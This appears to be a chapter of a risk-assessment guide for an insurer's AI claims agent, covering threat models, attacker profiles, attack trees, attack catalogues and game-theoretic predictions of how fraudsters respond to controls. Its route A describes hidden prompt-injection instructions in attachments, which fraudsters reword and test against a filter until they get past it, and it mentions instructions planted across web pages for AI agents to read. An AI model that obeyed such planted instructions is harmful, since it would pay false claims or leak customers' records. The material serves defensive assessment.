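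The best-known evidence that real attackers switch to other kinds of attack when a control gets in their way comes from airports, which began installing metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. After the detectors were introduced, skyjackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose.

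This movement of attacks from a protected route or target to another is called displacement, and it is easy to miss. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an article about Enders's research, describes a 1978 study by the economist William Landes that correctly found far fewer hijackings in the three years after the detectors went in. When Enders also looked at other kinds of attack, he found that they had replaced hijackings roughly one for one.

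Attackers who are blocked from one kind of attack may switch to a more harmful one. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than skyjackings. They describe a similar pattern at US embassies, where stronger security led to fewer attacks inside the grounds but more attacks on diplomats elsewhere. Some hijackers also got past metal detectors by smuggling plastic guns on board or threatening to ignite bottles of liquid that they said was flammable.

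The evidence is well known but limited. *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism programme with even moderate rigour. Its airport security results combine five studies. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not five independent confirmations.

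Blocking an attack doesn't always displace it to another target or method. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. They found some displacement, but also some of the opposite effect, in which a control reduces attacks it wasn't designed to stop. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a blocked fraudster will give up, or that every blocked fraud will reappear elsewhere.

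### What carries over to AI systems

The point about learning applies more strongly to the claims agent than to bioterrorism, because a fraudster can test reworded invoices on the agent itself, or on a copy of the filter, and then use the wording that works, whereas a terrorist group can't easily rehearse the release of a pathogen. The supplier's 5% may be accurate for its sample attacks, but this fraudster's chance of success given an attack is close to 100%. With the other figures unchanged, the expected loss rises from £1,600 to nearly £32,000.

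Controls can displace fraud too, but only if something limits how much the fraudster can do, such as time or the supply of stolen identities. Brown and Cox's attacker has the resources for only one attack, while a fraudster can email the claims agent and ring the call centre on the same afternoon. Without a limit, the fraudster is probably using both routes already, so blocking the emails would not push fraud towards the call centre.

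The self-defeating ranking matters less because few fraudsters will see an insurer's risk register. They can still infer some of it from the controls they run into, or from a supplier that advertises which attacks its filter blocks.

Re-estimating attack probabilities after every change is also more practical for an insurer than it was for DHS. Bioterrorist attacks are very rare, whereas an insurer may see attempted fraud every week and can find out fairly quickly whether a new control has changed it. The insurer would need to record both failed and successful attempts and, where it can, separate those by gangs from those by amateurs.

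For much of the register, a fixed probability is perfectly adequate. The rate at which the agent misreads dates, for instance, doesn't depend on what the insurer does to stop fraud. (People can respond to protection even where there is no attacker. The National Research Council mentions that better flood defences encourage building on flood plains, and claims staff who trust a filter may likewise stop checking what it lets through.)

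A fixed probability can also work for attackers who don't choose among targets. Somebody might hide the same instruction in thousands of web pages, hoping some company's AI agent will read one. How often the claims agent reads such a page doesn't depend on the insurer's controls, so the insurer can count the cases and project the rate forward. It should revise the figure when the text in circulation changes, but needn't expect these attackers to adapt to its filter.

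Brown and Cox's condition is a useful test for cases between these and the determined fraudster. If the attacker could learn nothing that would change what they do next, a single probability is enough. Otherwise, the risk register should at least state the assumption behind the probability, for example "5%, if fraudsters have not been able to test the filter", so that the next reviewer can check it.

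## Describing attackers, their aims and their routes

An adversary-aware assessment begins with a threat model, which is a written description of the system, its possible attackers, their aims and the routes open to them. An attack route is a sequence of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. For the claims agent, the threat model might be six pages long, with a diagram, a list of things worth stealing or damaging, a few attacker profiles and a tree of routes. It doesn't need probabilities yet, because assessors can't sensibly estimate how likely an attack is until they have decided who would carry it out.

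### Drawing the system

The assessors draw every component that handles a claim, with arrows for the data that passes between components. Then they mark every point where people outside the insurer's control can supply input. Emails and attachments are obvious entry points, but drawing a diagram usually reveals others. For example, the claims agent compares repair invoices with a feed of typical repair prices, which the insurer buys from a data company.

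| What the agent reads | Who can change it | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone with an email address | Deciding whether a claim is valid and how much to pay |
| Policy records | Customers, call centre staff, administrators | Checking the cover and finding the bank account to pay |
| Repair-price feed | The data company, and the garages that report prices to it | Checking that an invoice is reasonable |
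| Its own instructions and settings | The insurer's administrators, the model's supplier | Applying the rules, including the £2,000 ceiling |

The diagram should also show what the agent can do. The claims agent can make payments, open any policy record and reply to emails. Because it also reads strangers' emails, it could send one customer's records to someone else, although nobody designed it to do that.

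The engineers who run the system should check the diagram. If the claims team added the price feed a month after launch, the original design documents won't show it, and a threat model based on them will omit it too.

### What an attacker could gain or damage

Next, the assessors list what is at stake. The NIST attack taxonomy is a useful prompt here because it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. For generative AI, the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues includes four goals that apply directly to the claims agent:

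- Availability: somebody floods the agent with complicated claims, so honest customers wait for weeks.
- Integrity: the agent pays a false claim or refuses a valid one.
- Privacy: the agent reveals a customer's address or medical details.
- Misuse: somebody gets the agent to write scam emails, which go out from the insurer's own address.

An attacker can use one method for several goals. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under the first three, so an assessor who writes only "prompt injection" in the risk register has not recorded what the insurer could lose.

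The insurer should add anything specific to its business. For example, details of how the agent decides which claims to pay are worth little in themselves, but one fraudster could sell them to another.

### Profiling the attackers

An attacker profile covers what the attacker wants, how skilled they are, what they know about the system, what access they already have, how much money they can spend and how long they will keep trying. Many organisations use only a phrase such as "skilled attacker", which two assessors can interpret quite differently.

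In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found the same problem. Some policies use labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and others describe no attacker at all. One of the more specific policies, from the company Magic, describes someone with the computing knowledge of a talented undergraduate, three months to spend and $1 million of computing power.

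Zhang's taxonomy, dated June 2026, is for developers who are deciding whether to release an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. They can't recall such a model or monitor how people use it, so they have to think about attackers beforehand. Zhang concentrates on two dangers: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The taxonomy rates an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

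| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Achieves things the field thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
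| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

Zhang based the tiers for money partly on what real attackers had spent. In one analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The tiers for time are less reliable, because they combine how long terrorists spent planning with how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. Zhang treats both durations as rough proxies.

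Two worked profiles show the benefit of separate ratings. One is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, with expert knowledge, little money and months to spend. The other is a criminal group of five people with more money and better AI skills, but less knowledge of their targets and only days to spend. Zhang would test a model differently for each, although both could count as "moderately capable". For the researcher, the test would measure how much the model helps an expert to plan, and for the group, how well it fills gaps in their knowledge.

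The tiers can be hard to apply consistently. Zhang describes the criminal group's skill with AI as intermediate but gives it the tier labelled "advanced". The group also rents its infrastructure, but its rating is meant for attackers who own theirs. An insurer that borrows the scheme should have two people rate each attacker separately and discuss any differences. Zhang also lets an unsure assessor give a range of tiers, which is better than a falsely precise rating.

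An insurer would need to add two things. None of the six attributes covers the attacker's aim, although Zhang mentions aims when describing the two examples. There is also no attribute for knowledge of a particular target's defences, since a developer about to release a model doesn't know where people will use it. Both matter a great deal for the claims agent, as these three invented profiles show:

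| | Fraud ring | Disgruntled employee | Opportunistic claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Steady income from many small payments | Revenge on the insurer | One inflated payment |
| Skill | Good at forgery and false identities, and can hire a programmer | Knows claims work well but has little technical skill | Can use a chatbot and edit a photograph |
| Knowledge of the system | Learns from every claim it sends | Knows the ceiling, the filter and which claims staff check | Has read the insurer's website |
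| Access | Several policies in other people's names | A staff login, until the insurer cancels it | Their own policy |
| Money | Tens of thousands of pounds | Very little | Almost none |
| Patience | Months | Weeks, or one angry afternoon | A day or two |

A real insurer would draw on its fraud investigators' case files and mark which entries are guesses. The idea that a ring learns as it goes has some professional support. In a foreword to *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), Dan Stiving, a head of cybercrime and fraud intelligence, writes that cybercriminals work together to probe institutions' defences and scale up their attacks as soon as they find an opening. He adds that an isolated problem can become a serious fraud attack within hours.

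Attackers can also work together. If the fraud ring pays the employee to describe the filter, it adds the employee's knowledge to its own money and patience. The assessors don't need a fourth column for this, but they should note it, or they may assume that only staff know how the filter works.

### Three routes to a false payment

Route A is hidden instructions in an attachment, a form of prompt injection that the filter is meant to catch. The fraud ring is the most likely attacker to use this route because it has the resources to try different wordings.

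Route B is fabricated evidence, such as generated photographs of a flood or an invoice from a garage that did no work. The filter doesn't catch this evidence because it contains no instructions. The agent reads the invoice correctly and accepts it as genuine, as a human claims handler might. This is the most natural route for the opportunistic claimant, who may only want to make a real dent look worse.

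In route C, the attacker tampers with the repair-price feed. If the feed gives the price of a £500 bumper as £1,500, the agent will accept an inflated invoice that it would otherwise have queried. An attacker might break into the data company, bribe one of its staff or get friendly garages to report false prices. The disgruntled employee could use the same route to make the agent refuse honest claims, by making the prices in the feed too low.

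Security specialists often set out routes like these as an attack tree. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and each branch divides it into smaller steps. At an "and" branch the attacker needs every step below it, while at an "or" branch any one is enough. A simple tree for the fraud ring might look like this:

- **Goal: collect money on a false claim** (and)
  - Control a policy (or)
    - Take one out under a false name
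    - Take over a real customer's policy
  - Get the claim approved (or)
    - Route A (and)
      - Get hidden instructions past the filter
      - Have the agent follow them
    - Route B (and)
      - Produce evidence that fits the policy
      - Have the agent believe it
    - Route C (and)
      - Change prices in the feed
      - Send an invoice inflated to match
    - Go round the agent, for example by deceiving the call centre
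  - Receive the payment in a bank account that the ring controls

The tree helps the insurer see which attacks each control would affect. A filter that blocks hidden instructions closes route A but leaves open the other ways to get a claim approved. A check that the bank account belongs to the policyholder would make every route harder to profit from, because the ring always has to collect the money. Neither control would stop the employee who wants honest claims refused. That goal needs a separate tree, with no false policy or bank account in it.

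Assessors can stop dividing a step once it is specific enough to test or control. They will later add costs and chances of success to each step. They should also record how the attacker might learn, since a tree of the final attack can easily leave out the small trial claims that a fraud ring sends first.

### What the catalogues add

Once the assessors have drafted their own routes, they can check them against published catalogues of attacks. The main catalogues for AI divide up the subject differently.

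NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows everything about the system, "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing, and "gray-box" in between. The opportunistic claimant's attack is close to black-box. The disgruntled employee's is gray-box, because the employee knows the insurer's controls but not the model's internal workings.

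The 2025 edition had less than a page on the security of agents. The November 2026 draft, SP 2400-102, concentrates on them, and NIST has added a separate index of attacks on agents so that people can cite individual entries. An insurer could put those citations in its risk register, along with the edition, since the draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026 and may change. The taxonomy is less helpful on who would attack an insurer or how they would make money from a successful attack.

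MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that two of the tactics are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers the levels of access an attacker can gain to a model, from sending it queries to holding a full copy. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

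ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The May 2026 release had about 101 techniques, according to CyberDefenders, and EC-Council, a training and certification company, later counted 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. A threat model should therefore state which release its assessors used.

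Zhang's criticism that ATLAS is retrospective, because it is organised around what attackers have already done, is only partly fair. ATLAS labels each technique by the strength of its evidence, and uses "feasible" for those that have worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. An assessor can use it to decide what to examine first, but shouldn't discard every technique that criminals haven't used yet.

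The non-profit OWASP publishes Top 10 lists of the most serious software weaknesses, including one for applications built on large language models and, since December 2025, one for agents. OWASP (2025) says that hundreds of experts helped shape the agent list and that its entries are a response to real incidents, such as hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names several of the entries, including "Agent Goal Hijack", which matches route A, and "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", which is a reasonable place to look for route C. A claims manager can read the list in a few minutes, but the assessors still have to work out who would exploit each weakness and in what order.

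Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, checked how well two of these catalogues fit together. They took 52 ATLAS case studies and sorted them by the categories in OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications. The match was substantial but uneven, with three kinds of gap:

- Some OWASP categories had few ATLAS cases. An assessor who looks only at past cases could overlook them.
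- Some weaknesses were specific to one type of input, such as images or sound. The claims agent reads photographs as well as text, so its assessors need to look at each type separately.
- The OWASP list did not capture what attackers do to prepare. For the insurer, this could include the ring's trial claims and its practice on a copy of the filter.

The third gap matters most when attackers adapt, because they learn about the controls during preparation. But the study can't show how common each kind of attack is. ATLAS relies partly on submitted cases, so a category may have few cases because attackers rarely use it or because victims rarely report it. The comparison also can't reveal attacks that both catalogues miss.

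In a broader comparison, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rated ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists on seven aspects of coverage. They found gaps in all of them and gave Cisco's own framework full marks. They also wrote that ATLAS didn't cover systems with multiple agents or tools, although MITRE had added techniques for agents three months earlier. Their ratings are useful as a list of topics to check, but they are a poor basis for choosing a catalogue.

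### Where to start and how many profiles to write

Assessors can begin with the system, the assets or the attackers. Starting with the system helps find entry points but can produce a long list of routes that nobody would bother to use. Directors find assets easier to discuss, though they may overlook things that only an attacker values, such as an email address that customers trust. Starting with attackers works well for an insurer with good fraud intelligence, but it skews the assessment towards criminals the insurer has already caught.

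For the claims agent, the system is probably the best place to start, because it is small enough to draw on one page. The assessors can then check their work against the other lists. If they have listed medical records as an asset but no profile includes anyone who wants them, they have probably missed an attacker.

The insurer's three attacker profiles omit an abusive former partner, who might try to get a customer's new address from the agent. This person wants one record, not money, so the payment ceiling and the bank account check are irrelevant. The insurer should add a fourth profile for this kind of attacker.

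Two profiles are worth keeping separate if the attackers would take different routes or respond differently to a control. A claimant who exaggerates a dent and one who invents one can probably share a profile. Four or five profiles may be enough for the claims agent, and a team will struggle to keep fifteen up to date.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to use a catalogue as a checklist. The assessors copy its entries into a spreadsheet and write "filter in place" or "not applicable" beside each one. The resulting threat model looks thorough, but its routes follow the catalogue's order and could describe any company's chatbot. A reviewer can check for this mistake by looking for something specific to the insurer, such as the repair-price feed. Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a starting point and say that it isn't exhaustive.

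Another is to leave out routes that don't go through the AI component. If every route in the tree ends with the agent making a mistake, the assessors have probably forgotten the call centre, stolen passwords and dishonest staff. This often happens when nobody from the fraud department took part. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) describes how fraud analysts see one part of an incident and cyber defenders see another, while the fraudster moves freely between them.

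Their answer is F3, a catalogue that MITRE released in April 2026 for both groups to use. Its seven tactics run from reconnaissance to "monetization", where fraudsters turn what they have taken into usable money. That would help the insurer fill in the last branch of its tree. However, Bergeron and colleagues focused the first release on fraud against banks and left out fraud that is purely physical, social or paper-based, such as a staged car crash with a claim sent by post.

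Some organisations also consult security staff too late. Suppose the insurer's security staff first see the claims agent a week before launch, when the insurer has already signed the supplier's contract and connected the agent to its records. They can suggest another filter, but they can no longer easily change the design. A month or two earlier, they might have asked that the agent open only the record of the customer whose claim it is handling, which would have made it much harder for the former partner to get the address. A reviewer can spot late consultation by comparing the dates of the threat model and the contract, and by checking whether every recommended control is an addition to a finished system. McNamara's advice to involve operational security staff when choosing a system would avoid the problem, provided they get a diagram to work from.

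## Predicting how attackers respond to a control

Once the insurer has listed the routes, it can compare controls by predicting which route attackers will take with each control in place. The simplest method is to compare the attackers' profits on each route. Leader-follower games, adversarial risk analysis and robust optimisation extend this to cases where the insurer must weigh the cost of its controls or knows less about its attackers.

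### Comparing profits by route

For each route, the assessors estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, how much a success pays, and how much an attempt costs the attacker. The expected profit per attempt is:

Profit = chance of success × gain − cost

They assume that attackers take the most profitable route, or give up if none is profitable. Then they repeat the calculation with each control in place, allowing for attackers who rewrite their attacks to get past it.

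Suppose fraudsters make 500 attempts a year on the claims agent, and each success pays the full £2,000. (These invented figures replace the rougher ones behind the risk matrix.)

| Route | Chance of success | Cost per attempt | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden instructions | 20% | £20 | £380 |
| B: fabricated evidence | 10% | £40 | £160 |
| C: tampered price feed | 30% | £550 | £50 |

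Fraudsters use route A, and the insurer loses 500 × 0.20 × £2,000 = £200,000 a year. Route C succeeds most often, but breaking into a data company or bribing its staff costs so much that route A is more profitable.

The insurer is considering two controls. A filter would cut the success rate of the hidden instructions now in circulation from 20% to 2%. Alternatively, the insurer could lower the limit on unreviewed payments from £2,000 to £500.

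Assessors who assume that fraudsters will carry on as before would choose the filter, because they would expect annual losses of 500 × 0.02 × £2,000 = £20,000 with it and 500 × 0.20 × £500 = £50,000 with the lower limit.

But fraudsters can reword their instructions. Suppose testers find that reworded attacks get past the filter 8% of the time and cost £60 each because they take more work. Route A then pays 0.08 × £2,000 − £60 = £100, which is less than the £160 from fabricated evidence. Fraudsters move to route B, which the filter doesn't check, and the insurer loses 500 × 0.10 × £2,000 = £100,000.

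The next table repeats the calculation for each choice of controls. For route A, it uses whichever wording, old or new, is worth more to the attacker.

| Control | Profit on A | Profit on B | Profit on C | Route used | Loss if fraudsters carry on as before | Loss if they respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £380 | £160 | £50 | A | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Filter | £100 | £160 | £50 | B | £20,000 | £100,000 |
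| £500 limit | £80 | £10 | −£400 | A | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Both | −£10 | £10 | −£400 | B | £5,000 | £25,000 |

Once the assessors account for displacement, the limit works better than the filter. The filter still halves the loss, but the fixed estimate understates the residual risk by a factor of five. The estimate for the limit doesn't change, because fraudsters have no better route to move to.

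The result depends on what limits the fraudsters. Assuming a fixed number of attempts makes sense if they run short of stolen identities. If they are limited by money instead, with £10,000 a year to spend, they will choose the route with the most profit per pound. With the filter, that is still route B, but £10,000 buys only 250 attempts at £40 each, so the loss is 250 × 0.10 × £2,000 = £50,000. With the lower limit, they can still afford 500 attempts on route A, and the loss is also £50,000. However, a successful fraud ring can reinvest what it steals, so a tight budget may not last long.

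### Leader-follower games

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses a control, and the attacker observes it and responds. Analysts solve the game backwards by working out the attacker's best response to every possible control, then picking the control that leaves the defender best off after accounting for its cost.

Wang and Neil (2021) give a small example in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, in which a company must decide whether to defend an information asset. An attack succeeds 80% of the time if the company doesn't defend it and 20% of the time if it does. Attacking costs the attacker 100 units, and a success pays 200. Defending costs the company 100, and a successful attack costs it 200.

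The attacker expects to gain 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 from attacking an undefended asset and to lose 60 from attacking a defended one, so a rational attacker attacks only if the company does not defend the asset. The company therefore expects to lose 160 without the defence and 100 with it, so it should defend.

If the defence cost 150 and the other numbers stayed the same, it would still be worth buying, because it deters the attack and 150 is less than 160. An analyst who assumed that the attack would come regardless would put the total at 150 + 0.2 × 200 = 190 and reject the defence. Assuming fixed probabilities can therefore lead analysts to undervalue a deterrent, as well as to overvalue a filter.

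Most defenders don't know enough to use this method. The defender has to know the attacker's costs and gains, and the attacker has to be able to see the defence before acting. An insurer facing a professional fraud ring might come close to meeting these conditions if its investigators know what forged documents cost and the ring has sent enough trial claims to learn the controls.

### Adversarial risk analysis

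Adversarial risk analysis is for defenders who know roughly what attackers want but can't put exact numbers on it. David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced it in 2009. The defender works through the attacker's decision many times with different plausible inputs:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each thing the defender doesn't know about the attacker, such as the cost of an attempt, the value of a success, and how likely the attacker thinks success is.
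2. Draw one value from each distribution and find the attacker's best choice, including not attacking at all.
3. Repeat this many times. If the attacker chooses route B in 60% of the draws, the probability of route B is 60%.
4. Do the same for every control, then choose the control with the best expected result for the defender.

The analysis now produces the probability of each attack, as the National Research Council had asked in its review of the bioterrorism assessment.

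For the claims agent, suppose the insurer doesn't know what fabricated evidence costs, and thinks that anything from £40 to £140 per attempt is equally likely. With the filter in place, rewritten attacks on route A pay £100. Route B pays £200 minus its cost, so it is the better choice whenever it costs less than £100. That happens in 60% of draws. In the other 40%, fraudsters stay with route A and the loss is 500 × 0.08 × £2,000 = £80,000. The expected loss is:

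0.6 × £100,000 + 0.4 × £80,000 = £92,000

This is close to the earlier £100,000, and the limit is still the better control, at £50,000. The estimate for both controls together changes much more. With both in place, Route B pays £50 minus its cost, which is a profit in only 10% of draws, and no other route pays anything. The expected loss falls from £25,000 to £2,500 because fraudsters usually give up. An insurer shouldn't put much trust in that figure, because when profits are close to zero, a small error in the estimated costs can change whether an attack is predicted.

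*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) separates three kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, since an attack may or may not work. The second is uncertainty about the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs. The third is uncertainty about how the attacker makes decisions. For example, an analyst might give a one-third chance to each of three types of attacker: one who calculates a full game-theory solution, one who doesn't think about the defender at all, and one who assumes the defender doesn't think about the attacker.

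This matters most when attackers can't see a control and have to guess. If the insurer checked claims at random, for example, a fraudster would have to predict which claims it was likely to check, and the insurer would have to predict the fraudster's prediction. In principle this could go on forever, but Banks and colleagues report that people rarely think more than two steps ahead except in highly structured games such as chess.

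### Two published cases

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a Spanish document management company with 60 staff and 90 computers. The case is a simplified version of a real one, with disguised data. A competitor might flood the company's website with traffic to knock it offline and win over its customers. The company can buy protection in four sizes to absorb the traffic.

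The competitor chooses how many attacks to launch, from none to 30. Each attack costs €792 and carries a 0.2% risk of detection, which would cost the competitor about €2.4 million. The model computes the competitor's best choice 1,000 times for each size of protection, varying the competitor's beliefs about these risks, its appetite for risk and other inputs.

| Protection | Yearly cost | Simulated response |
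|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | Always attacks, with 29 or 30 attempts in about half the draws |
| 10 gigabits per second | €4,800 | Always attacks, but the number of attempts varies widely |
| 1,000 gigabits per second | €12,000 | Never attacks |

Only the largest size deterred the competitor. The best overall package combined that size with a firewall, a fire detection system and comprehensive insurance. The next-best packages scored almost as well, and experts had supplied many of the inputs, so Rios Insua and colleagues recommend checking whether small changes would alter the ranking.

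In the model, the competitor has only one kind of attack. Attackers who fail to take a website down usually move to another target or method, as the paper notes, so a competitor that "never attacks" in the model may in practice attack some other way. An insurer that copied this template for its filter and listed only route A would miss the displacement that matters most.

Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues adapt the approach to AI in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (2024), using a fleet of driverless rental cars as the example. They divide a car's systems into blocks and simulate how an attack spreads from one to the next. They estimate how often an AI component fails under attack using curves that show how its performance changes as attacks get stronger.

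Their attackers, a terrorist group and a criminal gang, can attack the fleet, attack one of two rival companies, or do nothing. The model can therefore represent attackers switching between companies, although it holds the rivals' defences constant. The best of the twelve packages the owner could afford cost €2,300 and combined basic insurance, protection for the AI models, and a tool for finding and patching weaknesses. In 5% of simulated years, losses exceeded €1.32 million without the two new defences and about €60,000 with the package.

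Neither case compares the predicted attacks with what real attackers did. The two cases show that an analyst can carry out the method and that it can change which controls look best, but not that its predictions are accurate.

### Robust optimisation

When the insurer can't justify any particular distribution, it can use robust optimisation, as Brown and Cox recommended for terrorism. The assessors list the ways attackers might plausibly behave, without estimating how likely each one is. They then find the largest loss that each control would allow and choose the control for which that loss is smallest.

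For the claims agent, the assessors might allow for attackers who use any profitable route, even if another pays more. This is reasonable because attackers have different access. Somebody who works at the data company may tamper with the price feed and never think of prompt injection. With the filter alone, route C is still profitable, and the worst loss is 500 × 0.30 × £2,000 = £300,000, the same as with no control. The lower limit makes route C unprofitable, so the worst loss falls to £50,000. With both controls, it is £25,000.

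The worst case depends on which behaviours the assessors include. If they also allow for attackers who don't mind losing money, the worst case under the lower limit is route C again, at £75,000, and adding the filter doesn't help. But those attackers would have to spend £275,000 to steal £75,000, which someone who hated the insurer might do but a fraud ring wouldn't.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, deal with this by penalising costly attacks. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. For each model of the attacker, they take the expected harm and subtract what the attack would cost. The worst case is the model with the highest result:

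Worst case = maximum of (expected harm − cost to the attacker)

Similar formulas in finance usually penalise a scenario for being improbable. Nagaraj and Lee argue that attackers choose their scenarios, so the penalty should reflect effort, skill and the risk of getting caught. They describe the result as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker maximises harm minus cost and the defender tries to limit it.

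Under the £500 limit, route C scores £75,000 − £275,000 = −£200,000 and route A scores £50,000 − £10,000 = £40,000, so route A is the worst case. This formula picks the same route as the profit comparison whenever the attacker gains exactly what the insurer loses. They can pick different routes when the loss and the gain differ. A leak of medical records could cost the insurer millions and earn a thief very little, so the formula would overstate that thief's interest in them, but it suits an attacker who wants to cause damage.

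The paper also simulates a customer service agent, with an attacker who can change several conditions, such as how often attacks occur and how far each one reaches. Changing one condition usually broke only some of the limits on acceptable harm. A moderate change to all of them broke every limit, with harm at 1.5 to 2.3 times the acceptable level. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem. Still, an assessor could include a few modest combined attacks in the set, as well as one extreme version of each.

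### Choosing a method

| Method | What the assessors need | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comparison | One estimate per route of the success rate, gain and cost | As a first step for any system whose attackers want money |
| Leader-follower game | The same estimates, plus the cost of each control | When attackers can observe the controls and the organisation has good intelligence about them |
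| Adversarial risk analysis | Ranges for the attackers' costs, aims and beliefs, and somebody who can build a simulation | When the decision is expensive and plausible inputs lead to different controls |
| Robust optimisation | A set of plausible behaviours, without probabilities | When the harm could be severe and there is little evidence about attackers |

Most organisations should begin with the profit comparison and change its inputs by hand. For the claims agent, the filter leaves a loss of £80,000 or £100,000 across the whole range of costs for route B, while the limit leaves £50,000. A simulation wouldn't change the choice between them, so the insurer doesn't need one.

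### Controls that reduce the gain on every route

The lower limit works well because it reduces what a fraudster can earn by any route through the agent. It affects expensive attacks most, because their costs stay the same while the gain shrinks. Tampering with the price feed, for example, goes from a profit of £50 to a loss of £400.

This advantage depends on the staff who review larger claims. The £50,000 estimate assumes that they catch every false claim above £500. If they missed more than 6% of claims with fabricated evidence, fraudsters would earn more from £2,000 claims sent to human review than from route A (0.06 × £2,000 − £40 = £80). If they missed 10%, as the agent does, the loss would return to £100,000 and the limit would have no advantage over the filter. The insurer should test its reviewers with fake claims before it relies on them.

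The lower limit also delays honest claimants, because a person now has to read every claim between £500 and £2,000, and the insurer has to pay that person. The limit saves £50,000 more than the filter. If there are 10,000 such claims a year, that extra saving is gone once each review costs more than £5 (before counting the cost of the filter), and a careful review would almost certainly cost more than that. With 2,000 such claims, the insurer could spend up to £25 on each. So although the limit is the better control against fraud, it may not be the better choice for the insurer overall.

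Other controls, such as the bank account check, work on several routes and inconvenience customers less. The insurer could also hold payments for a day or two, which would give staff time to notice twenty similar claims and cancel them. Nagaraj and Lee explain that such a delay can help where more monitoring can't, because nobody can step in between the decision and the harm if an action is instant and irreversible. They also find that better detection pushes an attacker with a fixed amount of effort towards irreversible harm, so an insurer that improves its monitoring should check which payments it still can't recall.

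### Objections to the methods

People often don't calculate their best option. Some fraudsters will keep sending old attacks out of habit, and others won't know that route B exists. If a share of attempts moves to route B after the filter is introduced and the rest continue with the old attacks, the loss is £20,000 plus £80,000 times that share. The filter is worse than the limit once 37.5% of attempts have moved. An insurer can therefore choose between the controls by judging whether at least that share would move, which is easier than judging whether every fraudster maximises profit.

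Attackers who don't want money are harder to model. An analyst could give the disgruntled employee a score for revenge and the abusive former partner a score for finding an address, but those scores would be guesses based on little evidence. Controls can also change what people want. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, note that security measures can make staff feel distrusted, so that they ignore procedures or find ways round them. If the insurer monitored its claims handlers too closely, it could make an insider attack more likely to succeed, and a profit table would not show that effect.

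Standard game theory models also assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and that both sides know this. This is a problem because attackers have good reason to hide theirs. Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption and takes only the defender's point of view, so there is also less to estimate. In a basic game with one insurer and three attackers, it requires three probability distributions by Joshi and colleagues' formula, compared with twelve for a Bayesian game, the version of game theory designed for incomplete information.

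Banks and colleagues show that the two approaches give the same answer when the attacker moves after seeing the control. With either approach, someone still has to decide that fabricated evidence costs between £40 and £140. If the true range is different, the simulation's result will be precise but unreliable. The simulation also can't include a route that the threat model left out.

Computing effort is a limit only for large problems. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (El-Amine, 2021) considers two sides that each divide their resources among several targets in steps of a tenth. An exact solution takes over a million computations with two targets, over 4 billion with three, and about 10 quadrillion with five. El-Amine proposes a faster approximation that uses most of the simulation on the options that look promising, and reports that it found the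 best choice in an example with a known answer. Wang and Neil say that standard simulations also can't easily take in new evidence during an attack. They replace the simulation with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that software can update as observations arrive.

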